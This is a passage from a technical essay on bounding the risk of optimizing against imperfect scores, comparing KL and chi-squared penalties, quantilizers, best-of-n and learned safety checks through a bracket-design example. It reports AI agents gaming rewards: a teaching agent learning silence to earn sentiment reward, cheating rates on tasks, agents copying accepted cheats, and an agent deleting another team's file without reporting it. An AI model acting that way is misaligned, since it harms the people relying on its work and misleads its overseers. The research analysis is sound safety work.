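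Light tails alone do not explain why training with a KL penalty usually works, because earlier research found that true quality eventually falls as training against a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true quality. They conclude that the penalty cannot be the only reason the method works.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested what happens when scores have heavy tails. They trained a small language model against a reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged but makes the extremes far larger. The stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

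The comparison probably favors the Rényi penalties slightly. All the runs used a penalty weight of 1, and for any given output distribution a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL divergence. The same weight therefore limits the search more strictly under a Rényi penalty, and some of the stability may have come from weaker optimization. The collapse under a KL penalty is still informative because the ranking of outputs never changed. Best-of-n and quantilization use only the ranking, so on the same set of draws they would have made the same choices before and after the change.

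Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the average best-of-n score for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. If the chance of a score above t shrinks like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1 for heavy tails, the average best score grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). This rules out runaway scores at a moderate n, but it doesn't ensure that true quality improves.

### Which design scores can have heavy tails

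Ratios are the most likely source of heavy-tailed errors. An engineer might score a bracket by its stiffness, the load divided by how far the bracket bends under it. If a fault in the simulation occasionally produces a bend close to zero, the stiffness becomes enormous. If the faulty bend value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its reciprocal exceeds t with probability 1/t, a tail so heavy that the average is infinite.

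A kernel's speedup is also a ratio, with the kernel's running time in the denominator, so a program that skips the work or interferes with the timer can get almost any score. Some circle-packing programs scored above 10 billion because of a faulty evaluator. Scores with a fixed range, such as the share of tests passed or a predictor's confidence between 0 and 1, are safer in this respect.

Strictly speaking, a score computed over a finite set of designs cannot have a heavy tail, because one design has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues note that the important condition is that the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values.

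### Bounding the score

The simplest remedy is to give the score an upper limit, B. A penalized search with penalty weight β can then make no design more than e^((B − m)/β) times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, where m is the average score under that distribution. This restores a cap on the density ratio, but the cap rises quickly as β falls.

In the bracket example with β = 1, capping the score at 2.33 reduces the chance of a loophole from 2.4% to 0.06%, while the average load score of sound brackets, measured without the cap, falls only from 1 to 0.94. With β = 0.5, the chance falls from 69% to 0.19% and the average from 2 to 1.63. As with a quantilizer, the cap works because it leaves the loopholes tied with the best 1% of brackets instead of ahead of them.

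Wahi gives a more general guarantee. If scoring errors all lie within a range of width M, the search can raise the average error by at most M × √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02 nats, this limit is a tenth of M. At ln 100 nats, it is about 1.5 × M, which adds no constraint because the average error cannot change by more than M anyway.

Changing the formula for a ratio is often better than clipping the result. An engineer can score a kernel by the fraction of running time it saves, which cannot exceed 1. The ReLU kernel's 374-fold speedup then becomes a saving of 99.7%, compared with 50% for a legitimate kernel that runs twice as fast. Taking the logarithm of a ratio is less reliable. In the stiffness example, the logarithm has an exponential tail, which is not heavy by the definition above, but Z is still infinite for any penalty weight of 1 or less. Percentiles always work because they run from 0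 to 1 whatever the original scores were.

Limiting the reward has a drawback if true quality itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits include rare, huge gains and losses. If its reward is clipped, gains or losses beyond the limit all count the same, however large they are. A drug search could have the same problem if a few molecules are a thousand times as potent as the rest, since a clipped score would rank them no higher than good ones.

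## Where the distribution of conventional designs comes from

The 1/q limit is relative to the reference distribution, so it protects users only as well as that distribution does. An engineer can take designs from a catalogue of past work, from a generative model trained on such a catalogue, or from a general language model asked to design as an engineer would. The bracket example assumed a perfect source, in which exactly one design in 10,000 was a loophole. Real sources differ from what competent engineers would produce, and selection by score can magnify the difference.

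### A catalogue of past designs

A catalogue contains only designs that someone has made, often with a service record. Its main weakness is its small size. Suppose a pump company has 300 brackets on file and the search picks at random from the top 1%, which is three brackets. If one conventional bracket in 10,000 is a loophole, there is a 3% chance that the file contains one. It would rank in the top three, so a third of searches would return it. The overall risk is 3% × 1/3, or 1%, as the limit for q = 0.01 allows. But every search uses the same file, so the risks are not independent. The company most likely has no loophole on file and therefore no risk, but if it does have one, it will install that bracket repeatedly.

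A small file also limits performance, because the search can do no better than the best of the 300 designs, and perhaps none of them fits a new pump. The contents depend on what people chose to keep. A file of brackets that survived years of use is safer than engineers' ordinary output, but a file that includes untested drafts may be less safe.

### Models that imitate past designs

A generative model can produce as many new brackets as the search needs, including brackets for pumps that aren't in the records. Training usually adjusts the model to give high probability to the recorded designs. This penalizes the model heavily for ruling out designs that engineers make, but only slightly for including designs they would never make.

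Suppose a model matches engineers' habits in 99% of its output, and in the other 1% draws brackets that no engineer would, with arms that taper almost to nothing. The KL divergence of the engineers' distribution from the model's is only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the model looks nearly perfect by the usual training measure. But if the invented brackets score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always returns one of them. The 1/q limit still holds, but relative to the model's distribution instead of the engineers'. To keep the risk of returning an invented design below 1% at q = 0.01, fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's designs can be invented. Confirming that with 95% confidence requires inspecting about 30,000 samples and finding none.

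Learned models can also be too narrow. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts on tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network gave a preferred action and a variance expressing its uncertainty. The variance should have grown in situations unlike the demonstrations, but it fell almost to zero. A KL penalty for such a network grows with the squared distance from the preferred action divided by the variance, so a standard deviation ten times too small makes that part of the penalty 100 times too large. The penalty then pulls the search toward a guess that no data supports. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data.

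A bracket model with the same fault might generate nearly identical brackets for a pump twice as heavy as any in its training data. A quantilizer would then have almost no variety to choose from, however many samples it drew.

### Why an imitator leaves room for unprecedented behavior

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal imitator gives some probability to things its demonstrators would never do. The paper considers an AI agent that takes a long series of actions to maximize a reward while keeping its KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people below a set limit.

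The imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, which is a way of preferring simple explanations. Programs that predict the people's actions well then gain weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the people well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on pursues near-maximal reward.
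3. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no data can favor one over the other.
4. The second program is longer by D bits, which describe the event, the reward and a way to search for a good policy. Its weight is therefore at least 1/2^D of the first program's.
5. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of roughly 1/2^D or more, so the agent can switch to that policy at a cost of about D × ln 2 nats.

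If D were 20, for illustration, the switch would use about 14 nats, and this amount wouldn't grow however long the agent then continued. More training data doesn't reduce the amount for a given event, and only makes simple unprecedented events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

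They also prove a general version of the problem with the tapering brackets. The search and the demonstrators can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the search is infinitely far from the demonstrators. They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures differences in probability instead of ratios. Under a limit on total variation, the search makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the imitator is perfect.

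As with other rare failures, a cap on the density ratio limits the risk of a switch better than a budget on KL divergence does. A budget of 14 nats lets the agent make a one-in-a-million switch certain, while a 0.01-quantilizer that samples complete plans can raise its probability to at most one in 10,000. A program that samples finished brackets also has no later step at which to switch. It can still receive an unprecedented request, such as one for the first pump to run in a vacuum, and the imitator then has no basis for ruling out simple shapes that an engineer would reject.

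### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent played the teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The agent's architecture kept it within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over each 256-token conversation. The researchers had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but a light penalty had no effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a heavy one kept the agent from learning.

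With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, because once a conversation contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget trying to produce silence but could not do so reliably.

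Ten nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the reference distribution produces it about once in 22,000 (e¹⁰) tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore probably farther from real conversations than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

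In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty turns were about as common at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

The experiment shows that a modest budget is enough to produce a simple behavior that people almost never show. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the theorem relies on reward-maximizing policies being simple, and silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The reward was also crude, since agents could earn it with empty replies. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to earn much reward, so the results describe only agents that optimized successfully.

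### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of credible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, if the share of thin-armed brackets is 5%, 1% or zero under three credible explanations of engineers' habits, the imitator never draws thin arms itself and draws thick arms 95% of the time. In the remaining 5% of cases, it asks an engineer to draw the bracket.

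If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineers do. A search within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the engineers, and for the same reason, the 1/q limit again holds relative to the engineers. By admitting less probable explanations, users can make the set as likely as they wish to contain the true one, as long as the imitator considered it in the first place.

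A larger set produces more disagreement, so the system asks for help more often. In an extreme case, every action gets a probability of zero and the system can only ask. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Requests must therefore become rare, but their number can keep growing. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, and the system would still ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps.

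The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but where failure could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to what people would do could hold back a system capable of much better work. Pessimism also doesn't remove failures that engineers themselves produce. If one in 10,000 of the brackets they draw exploits a loophole, the imitator may draw such brackets too.

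### Ordinary parts and strange wholes

Programs usually build a design from many small choices, such as the dimensions of a bracket or the tokens in a piece of code. A limit on each choice can be far too loose for the whole design, because the increases multiply. If a search can at most double the probability of each of 20 choices, it can make a complete bracket about a million times as likely.

The reference distribution can have a similar fault. Suppose 10% of conventional brackets have thin arms and 10% carry heavy pumps, but engineers never combine the two. A generative model that learned only the separate frequencies would put thin arms under a heavy pump in 1% of its brackets, and a 0.01-quantilizer might return only those brackets. An inspector who compared each feature separately with the catalogue would not notice the problem.

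If each bracket has exactly one description, translating all the descriptions into another format leaves the density ratio of every complete design unchanged. Edit counts and differences in dimensions do depend on the format, and they can be poor guides to function. In the search for cache programs, losing one step turned a valid program into one that discarded nothing. Wahi observes that a one-line instruction can greatly change a language model's behavior while a long addition has little effect, so limiting edits is different from limiting behavior. Similarly, moving a rib by two millimeters could bring the bracket's natural frequency into line with the pump's speed. A rule that every dimension must stay within 1% of a proven bracket's therefore doesn't provide a limit comparable to the 1/q limit.

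### Measuring distance on behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares limits on an agent's individual actions with limits on the situations those actions lead to. In one test, an agent chooses insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and its score puts too much weight on saving money. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than usual, each dose is close to normal practice, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure distance using the occupancy measure, which records how often the agent meets each situation and what it does there, giving less weight to later times.

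Their main theorem uses the correlation r between score and true quality under the reference distribution. It also uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average density ratio under the search's own output, minus 1. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference distribution,

gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

A designer who knows r can check whether the score has risen enough for the theorem to guarantee an improvement. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. If scores are normally distributed, q = 0.01 raises the average score by 2.67 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.96. At q = 0.1, the average rises by 1.76 standard deviations, and a correlation above 0.81 is enough. But estimating r requires measuring the true quality of conventional designs, and a modest sample can easily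 miss a rare failure.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in several simulators. In the traffic simulator, maximizing average speed led automated cars to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. In the tomato-watering game, a robot got a high score by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered. The table gives median true quality. Higher is better, and each row has its own units.

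| Task | Reference behavior | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on occupancy | Training on true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Switching to a chi-squared limit on actions hardly changed the insulin result (−74.8), so most of the improvement there came from measuring behavior. The figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because the researchers used true quality to pick the best penalty strength for each, and a real designer couldn't see true quality.

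When a program returns a finished design in one step, a cap on whole designs already covers behavior such as cracking. Measuring behavior matters more when an agent acts over many steps. Measuring behavior could also admit a bracket with a completely new shape that behaves like an ordinary one in every recorded respect. That would help a search find new designs, but it would be dangerous if the record covered load and weight and left out vibration.

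### Whether conventional designs are safe

A low failure rate among conventional designs is evidence of how they perform under the conditions they have faced. The history of bridges shows that established designs can fail when those conditions change. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents. They found a pattern of well-established types of bridge suddenly failing: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 and several box-girder bridges around 1970. Sibly and Walker blamed the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" rather than a failure to provide the strength that accepted methods required. A factor that hardly mattered in early, small examples became decisive as engineers extended the type.

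The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. It collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Nineteenth-century engineers had seen wind destroy suspension bridges, so they added stiffening trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind-driven motion and gradually left them out. Habits like adding these trusses and cables make a reference distribution protective, and a catalogue of designs from a period of cost cutting may be missing some of them.

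*Past and Future Failures*, by the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), adds that the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge disliked its type of construction, but virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was unusually long, so in that respect it stayed within engineers' experience. But its designer assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck it on the night it fell.

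Two footbridges fit the pattern, although neither collapsed. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after opening in 2000. Their designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps but ignored the weaker sideways force. Both bridges had a natural sideways frequency close to that of people walking. Once the bridges began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. A test with 150 people dancing on the Paris bridge had not revealed the problem. According to Petroski, all other footbridges shared the same assumption about loads. A search over long, light footbridges designed by the same methods could not have avoided the fault at any value of q.

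Accident records are weak evidence of how often extending a design goes wrong, because they leave out the successes. In 1993 Petroski named cable-stayed bridges as the type of bridge most likely to fail next. Their developers had intended spans of at most 1,200 feet, but new designs exceeded 3,000 feet by the time the steel-construction institute AISC published his *Patterns of Failure* (2006). Many cable-stayed bridges had trouble with vibrating cables, which engineers controlled with dampers, but Petroski acknowledged in 2004 that no completed one had failed catastrophically. Sibly and Walker offered the 30-year interval between disasters only as a point for discussion.

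In practice, the limit on risk in a bracket search depends on whether the new job resembles the old ones. Suppose conventional brackets fail once in 10,000 on fixed-speed pumps but once in 20 on a new variable-speed model. At q = 0.01, the risk is limited to 1% for the old pumps but has no limit for the new one. An engineer could discover this before searching by testing 60 randomly chosen conventional brackets on the new pump, which would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

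### Language models that cheat

A general language model can propose a bracket for almost any pump without a catalogue, but its tendencies then become part of the reference distribution. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

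The table shows how much selection could raise such rates if every cheating proposal outscored every honest one. In that case, a quantilizer multiplies the rate by 1/q, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Model | Cheating rate | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% | 80% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 16% | 80% | 100% |
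| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gray Swan's scenarios are not design tasks, so the rate for brackets could be much lower or higher. Some cheats would also not score well. But the lowest rate in the table is still 80 times the one in 10,000 assumed in the bracket example.

Asking the model to work honestly helps only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% without a warning and 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when warned.

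The proposals also need to be independent, because the caps for quantilizers and best-of-n assume separate draws from one fixed distribution. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If 100 proposals come from agents that share their work, an early cheat could therefore spread to most of them.

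An engineer can avoid this by drawing each proposal in a separate session. Withholding the scoring code also helps, because the model then can't optimize the score before the quantilizer ranks the proposals. But withholding too much information makes the designs worse. For example, a model can't make the GPU kernels fast without knowing the dimensions.

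## Adding a learned safety check to a limited search

An engineer whose reference distribution contains bad designs can try to screen them out before ranking the rest. A common pipeline draws n designs, discards those that a learned safety check rejects, and returns the highest scorer among the rest. The check is a model trained on examples of safe and unsafe designs. It rates each design between 0 and 1 and rejects any rated below a threshold b, such as 0.95. If no design passes, the pipeline returns nothing.

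*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes this pipeline for language models and separates two errors. Contamination is the unsafe share of the designs that the check accepts. Amplification is how much that share rises when the program then selects by score.

Suppose a check rejects nine in ten of the loophole brackets and accepts every sound one. Contamination falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The remaining loopholes still outscore almost every sound bracket, so best-of-n returns one whenever it draws one. At n = 100, the check cuts the chance of returning a loophole from 1% to 0.1%, but at n = 100,000 the chance is still 63%. The check lets the engineer draw ten times as many brackets at the same risk, but the risk still rises with n.

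### How selection amplifies the check's mistakes

Let A(t) be the probability that a single draw from the reference distribution is safe, passes the check and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for any t, the chance of returning an unsafe design is at least

(1 − A(t))ⁿ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ⁿ

This is the probability that at least one accepted unsafe draw scores above t and no accepted safe draw does. An unsafe design must win in that case. Swapping safe and unsafe in the same argument gives an upper bound on the probability that an unsafe design wins.

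If t is the highest score an accepted safe design can get, A(t) is zero and the lower bound becomes 1 − (1 − B(t))ⁿ. When accepted unsafe designs with scores above t make up 1% of the reference distribution, the probability that the program returns one of them is at least about 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500.

Even if safe designs have no maximum score, the chance of returning an unsafe design approaches 1 as the search draws more candidates, provided that very high scores are sufficiently more common among the accepted unsafe designs than among the safe ones. This condition holds when true quality has a limited range and scoring errors are normally distributed with a larger standard deviation among the unsafe designs. If very high scores are sufficiently more common among the safe designs instead, drawing more candidates makes the result safer.

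A related problem arises in programming even when no score ranks the accepted programs. Suppose a language model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. For any single task, the share of buggy programs among those that pass stays the same however many attempts the model makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that this share rises across many tasks, because the model solves the easy tasks early and false passes are more likely on the hard ones that remain. If false passes are harmful, extra attempts soon stop helping and then do more harm than good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms, on three sets of coding problems, that the rate of false passes is correlated with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. Extra attempts therefore can't be relied on to make up for a weak model's errors.

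### Why a low average error is not enough

Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which both learned models look very accurate. For example, suppose that one design in 10,000 is unsafe and that the check rates it 0.8, which just meets the threshold, when the correct rating is 0. The check rates everything else correctly, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.008. The scoring model overrates the unsafe design by 0.1 and makes no other mistakes, so its error is 0.001. That overestimate ranks the unsafe design first, so a search with 30,000 draws returns it 95% of the time.

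Classical optimizers have the same difficulty. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) warns that optimization can systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026), Thind, Liang and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. An optimizer looked for the cheapest design that a learned model predicted would meet a requirement, such as a minimum water pressure at every junction. The researchers added a safety margin to the prediction, large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random designs.

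The margin worked on random designs but did almost nothing for the ones that the optimizer returned.

| Simulation | Returned designs that fail, no margin | Returned designs that fail, with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In further runs on the first two simulations, the margin covered as few as 17% of the returned designs. It nearly always covered a larger share of random designs that were equally close to the model's acceptance limit, so closeness to the limit does not explain the failures. The optimizer was selecting designs for which the model was too permissive.

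As a remedy, Thind and colleagues propose testing the check on designs that the search returns. They fix a margin, run the search on 300 new problems, simulate each result, and accept the margin only if at most 19 results fail. This limit gives 95% confidence, across all 40 margins in their study, that no accepted margin has a failure rate above 12%. On fresh problems, the 22 accepted margins that they retested had failure rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected ones had rates of 13% to 20%.

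A bracket engineer could do the same by testing the brackets the search returns on a vibrating rig. But someone has to know which requirement to test, and any change to the search requires new tests.

### Limiting amplification with a chi-squared penalty

Another approach is to limit how strongly the search can favor any of the accepted designs. Wachi and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, the average density ratio minus 1:

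χ²(Q‖P) = (sum of Q(x)²/P(x) over all designs) − 1

In the earlier example, thin arms made up 10% of conventional brackets and half of the search's output. This gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.78 and a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. The two measures differ much more for rare designs. A search that always returns a one-in-a-million design has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of almost a million.

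Let P be the reference distribution after the check has removed its rejects, and let κ be the contamination. For any search Q over the accepted designs, the probability of returning an unsafe one differs from κ by at most

√(χ² × κ × (1 − κ))

If a search keeps χ² fixed, its limit does not depend on the number of draws, n. If κ is 1 in 10,000 and χ² is 99, as for a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is about 10%. A KL budget equal to the quantilizer's KL divergence would give a limit of 57%, and the quantilizer's density-ratio cap of 100 gives 1%.

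The algorithm that they build on this result is called constrained pessimistic sampling:

1. Draw n designs and discard those that the check rejects. If none remain, return nothing.
2. Clip the remaining scores to a fixed range.
3. Give each design the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
4. Return one design at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

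The penalty weight β sets the strength of the search. A design's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The search can make an accepted design at most 1 + (range of scores)/β times as likely as random selection among the accepted designs would. With a range of 4 and β = 1, the factor is 5, so contamination of 2.5% can grow to at most 12.5%.

The next table shows the results of four methods on the bracket example, each set so that the sound brackets it returns have an average score of 2. The last column shows the results with the addition of the check that rejects nine out of ten loopholes.

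| Selection method | Chance of a loophole, no check | Chance of a loophole, with check |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 69% | 18% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.75% | 0.075% |
| Best-of-27 | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| Quantilizer | 0.17% | 0.017% |

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty helps far more here than adding the check. The chi-squared penalty is still riskier than the last two methods, which use only the ranking, because it gives loopholes extra weight when they score far above everything else.

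### What pessimism gains and gives up

Without the safety check, this is essentially the method of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which calls it pessimistic because it allows that high scores on rare outputs may be errors. In best-of-n, more draws produce better outputs but also more overrated ones, so the bound on the resulting loss has one part that shrinks like 1/n and another that grows like √n. Pessimistic selection uses β instead of n to control caution, so once n is large enough, more draws do not weaken its guarantee.

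Three of the same researchers had earlier compared the two penalties for training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when true quality is between 0 and R, adding a chi-squared term limits the density ratio to roughly 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty alone allows about e^(R/β). If R/β is 10, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The measured gains depend on the quality of the score. In one test from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a small language model produced up to 8,192 answers to each grade-school math problem. With the smallest of four scoring models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single random answer, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the full set of tests were not statistically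 significant. The comparison also favors pessimistic selection because it used the best β but did not tune n. Laidlaw and colleagues also found little difference between chi-squared and KL penalties when they trained a language model, with true quality rising from 16.37 to 16.94 under the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 under the KL penalty.

Pessimistic selection can also miss gains when the score is reliable. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that it stopped improving early as they drew more answers. Their alternative estimates the shape of the top of the score distribution for each prompt, then moves toward a chi-squared penalty when many answers score near the maximum and toward a KL penalty when few do. This avoided both problems in their tests, but the rule uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish good top answers from overrated ones.

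### Tests with a safety check

Wachi and colleagues first simulated three kinds of design. In the reference distribution, 39% of designs were safe and passed the check, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the check rejected the other 60%. True quality was 0.8 for the safe designs and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The score was true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe designs and 1 for unsafe ones.

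As n rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of best-of-n's returned designs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. Constrained pessimistic sampling with β = 1 kept the share between 1.5% and 2.4%, but with β = 0.02 it reached 15% at the largest n. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe designs the same small error, best-of-n stopped returning unsafe designs by n = 32. All the safe designs were equally good, so the simulation doesn't measure how much the caution lowers quality.

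The language-model test used 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One model served as the safety check and another provided the score, while a separate classifier's labels served as the ground truth for which responses were unsafe. The table gives the share of responses returned by best-of-n that were unsafe.

| Safety check | Scoring model | n = 1 | n = 256 |
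|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama Guard | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

In the first row, most of the 13.4% came from prompts where a safe response also passed the check but an unsafe one outscored it. Prompts where only unsafe responses passed contributed 1.6 percentage points. Selection by score therefore accounts for the increase of 4.3 percentage points, far less than the increase in the simulation. Most of the failures reflect contamination, since the rate was already 9.1% at n = 1, where the score does not affect selection.

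With Skywork, selecting harder made the results safer because its highest scores went more often to safe responses. Pessimistic sampling lost part of that benefit, returning unsafe responses 8.7% of the time compared with 6.8% for best-of-n. It is guaranteed to limit how bad the results can get when the score favors unsafe designs, but not to improve them with every score.

These tests used text, and a classifier's rating of a response is weaker evidence than a physical test result, such as a cracked bracket. The theory also assumes independent draws. An agent that revises its designs after seeing the check's ratings violates that assumption, and could produce many more unsafe designs that pass.

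### Failures the check was never trained to find

Limiting the search controls how much it amplifies loopholes, but does not remove the loopholes that the safety check accepts. If nobody specified a type of failure, the check may accept every loophole that involves it. For example, if nobody thought of vibration, no training example labels a bracket unsafe because of it.

A check that lowers scores instead of rejecting candidates outright also misses failures that its model doesn't recognize. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a multiple of a predicted safety cost from each candidate's score. A calibration step on sample prompts sets the multiple to fit a budget for that cost.

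A check can even make the failures it misses more common. Suppose it rejects half of the sound brackets for unrelated reasons and accepts all the loopholes. Loopholes then make up 1 in 5,000 of the accepted brackets instead of 1 in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer that samples from the accepted brackets returns a loophole 2% of the time instead of 1%.

The engineer can avoid this by ranking all the draws, with the rejected ones at the bottom, and sampling from the top 1% of the full list. No design then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. If fewer than 1% of the draws pass the check, the program should return nothing, since the alternatives are to allow rejected designs or exceed the cap.

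## When limited searches are repeated or combined

A quantilizer's 1/q limit covers one choice from a fixed reference distribution. Engineering projects involve many choices, and several ordinary ways of combining them weaken the limit or remove it.

### Issuing many designs

Suppose a company uses a 0.01-quantilizer to design a separate bracket for each of 500 pumps. Each bracket has a 1% chance of being a loophole, so the company should expect five to break, compared with 0.05 with conventional brackets. The expected number of failures is 100 times higher, the same ratio as for a single bracket, but the chance that at least one bracket breaks rises from about 5% to over 99%. If the company installs a single quantilized design on all 500 pumps, the expected number is still five, but there is a 99% chance that none break and a 1% chance that they all do.

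Total harm stays within 100 times the conventional level only if it is the sum of the harm from each bracket. A plant with a main pump and a backup, each held by one bracket, might shut down only when both fail. Two independently drawn conventional brackets both break once in 100 million cases, compared with once in 10,000 cases for two independently quantilized brackets. Quantilizing therefore makes a shutdown 10,000 times as likely.

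### Choosing parts separately

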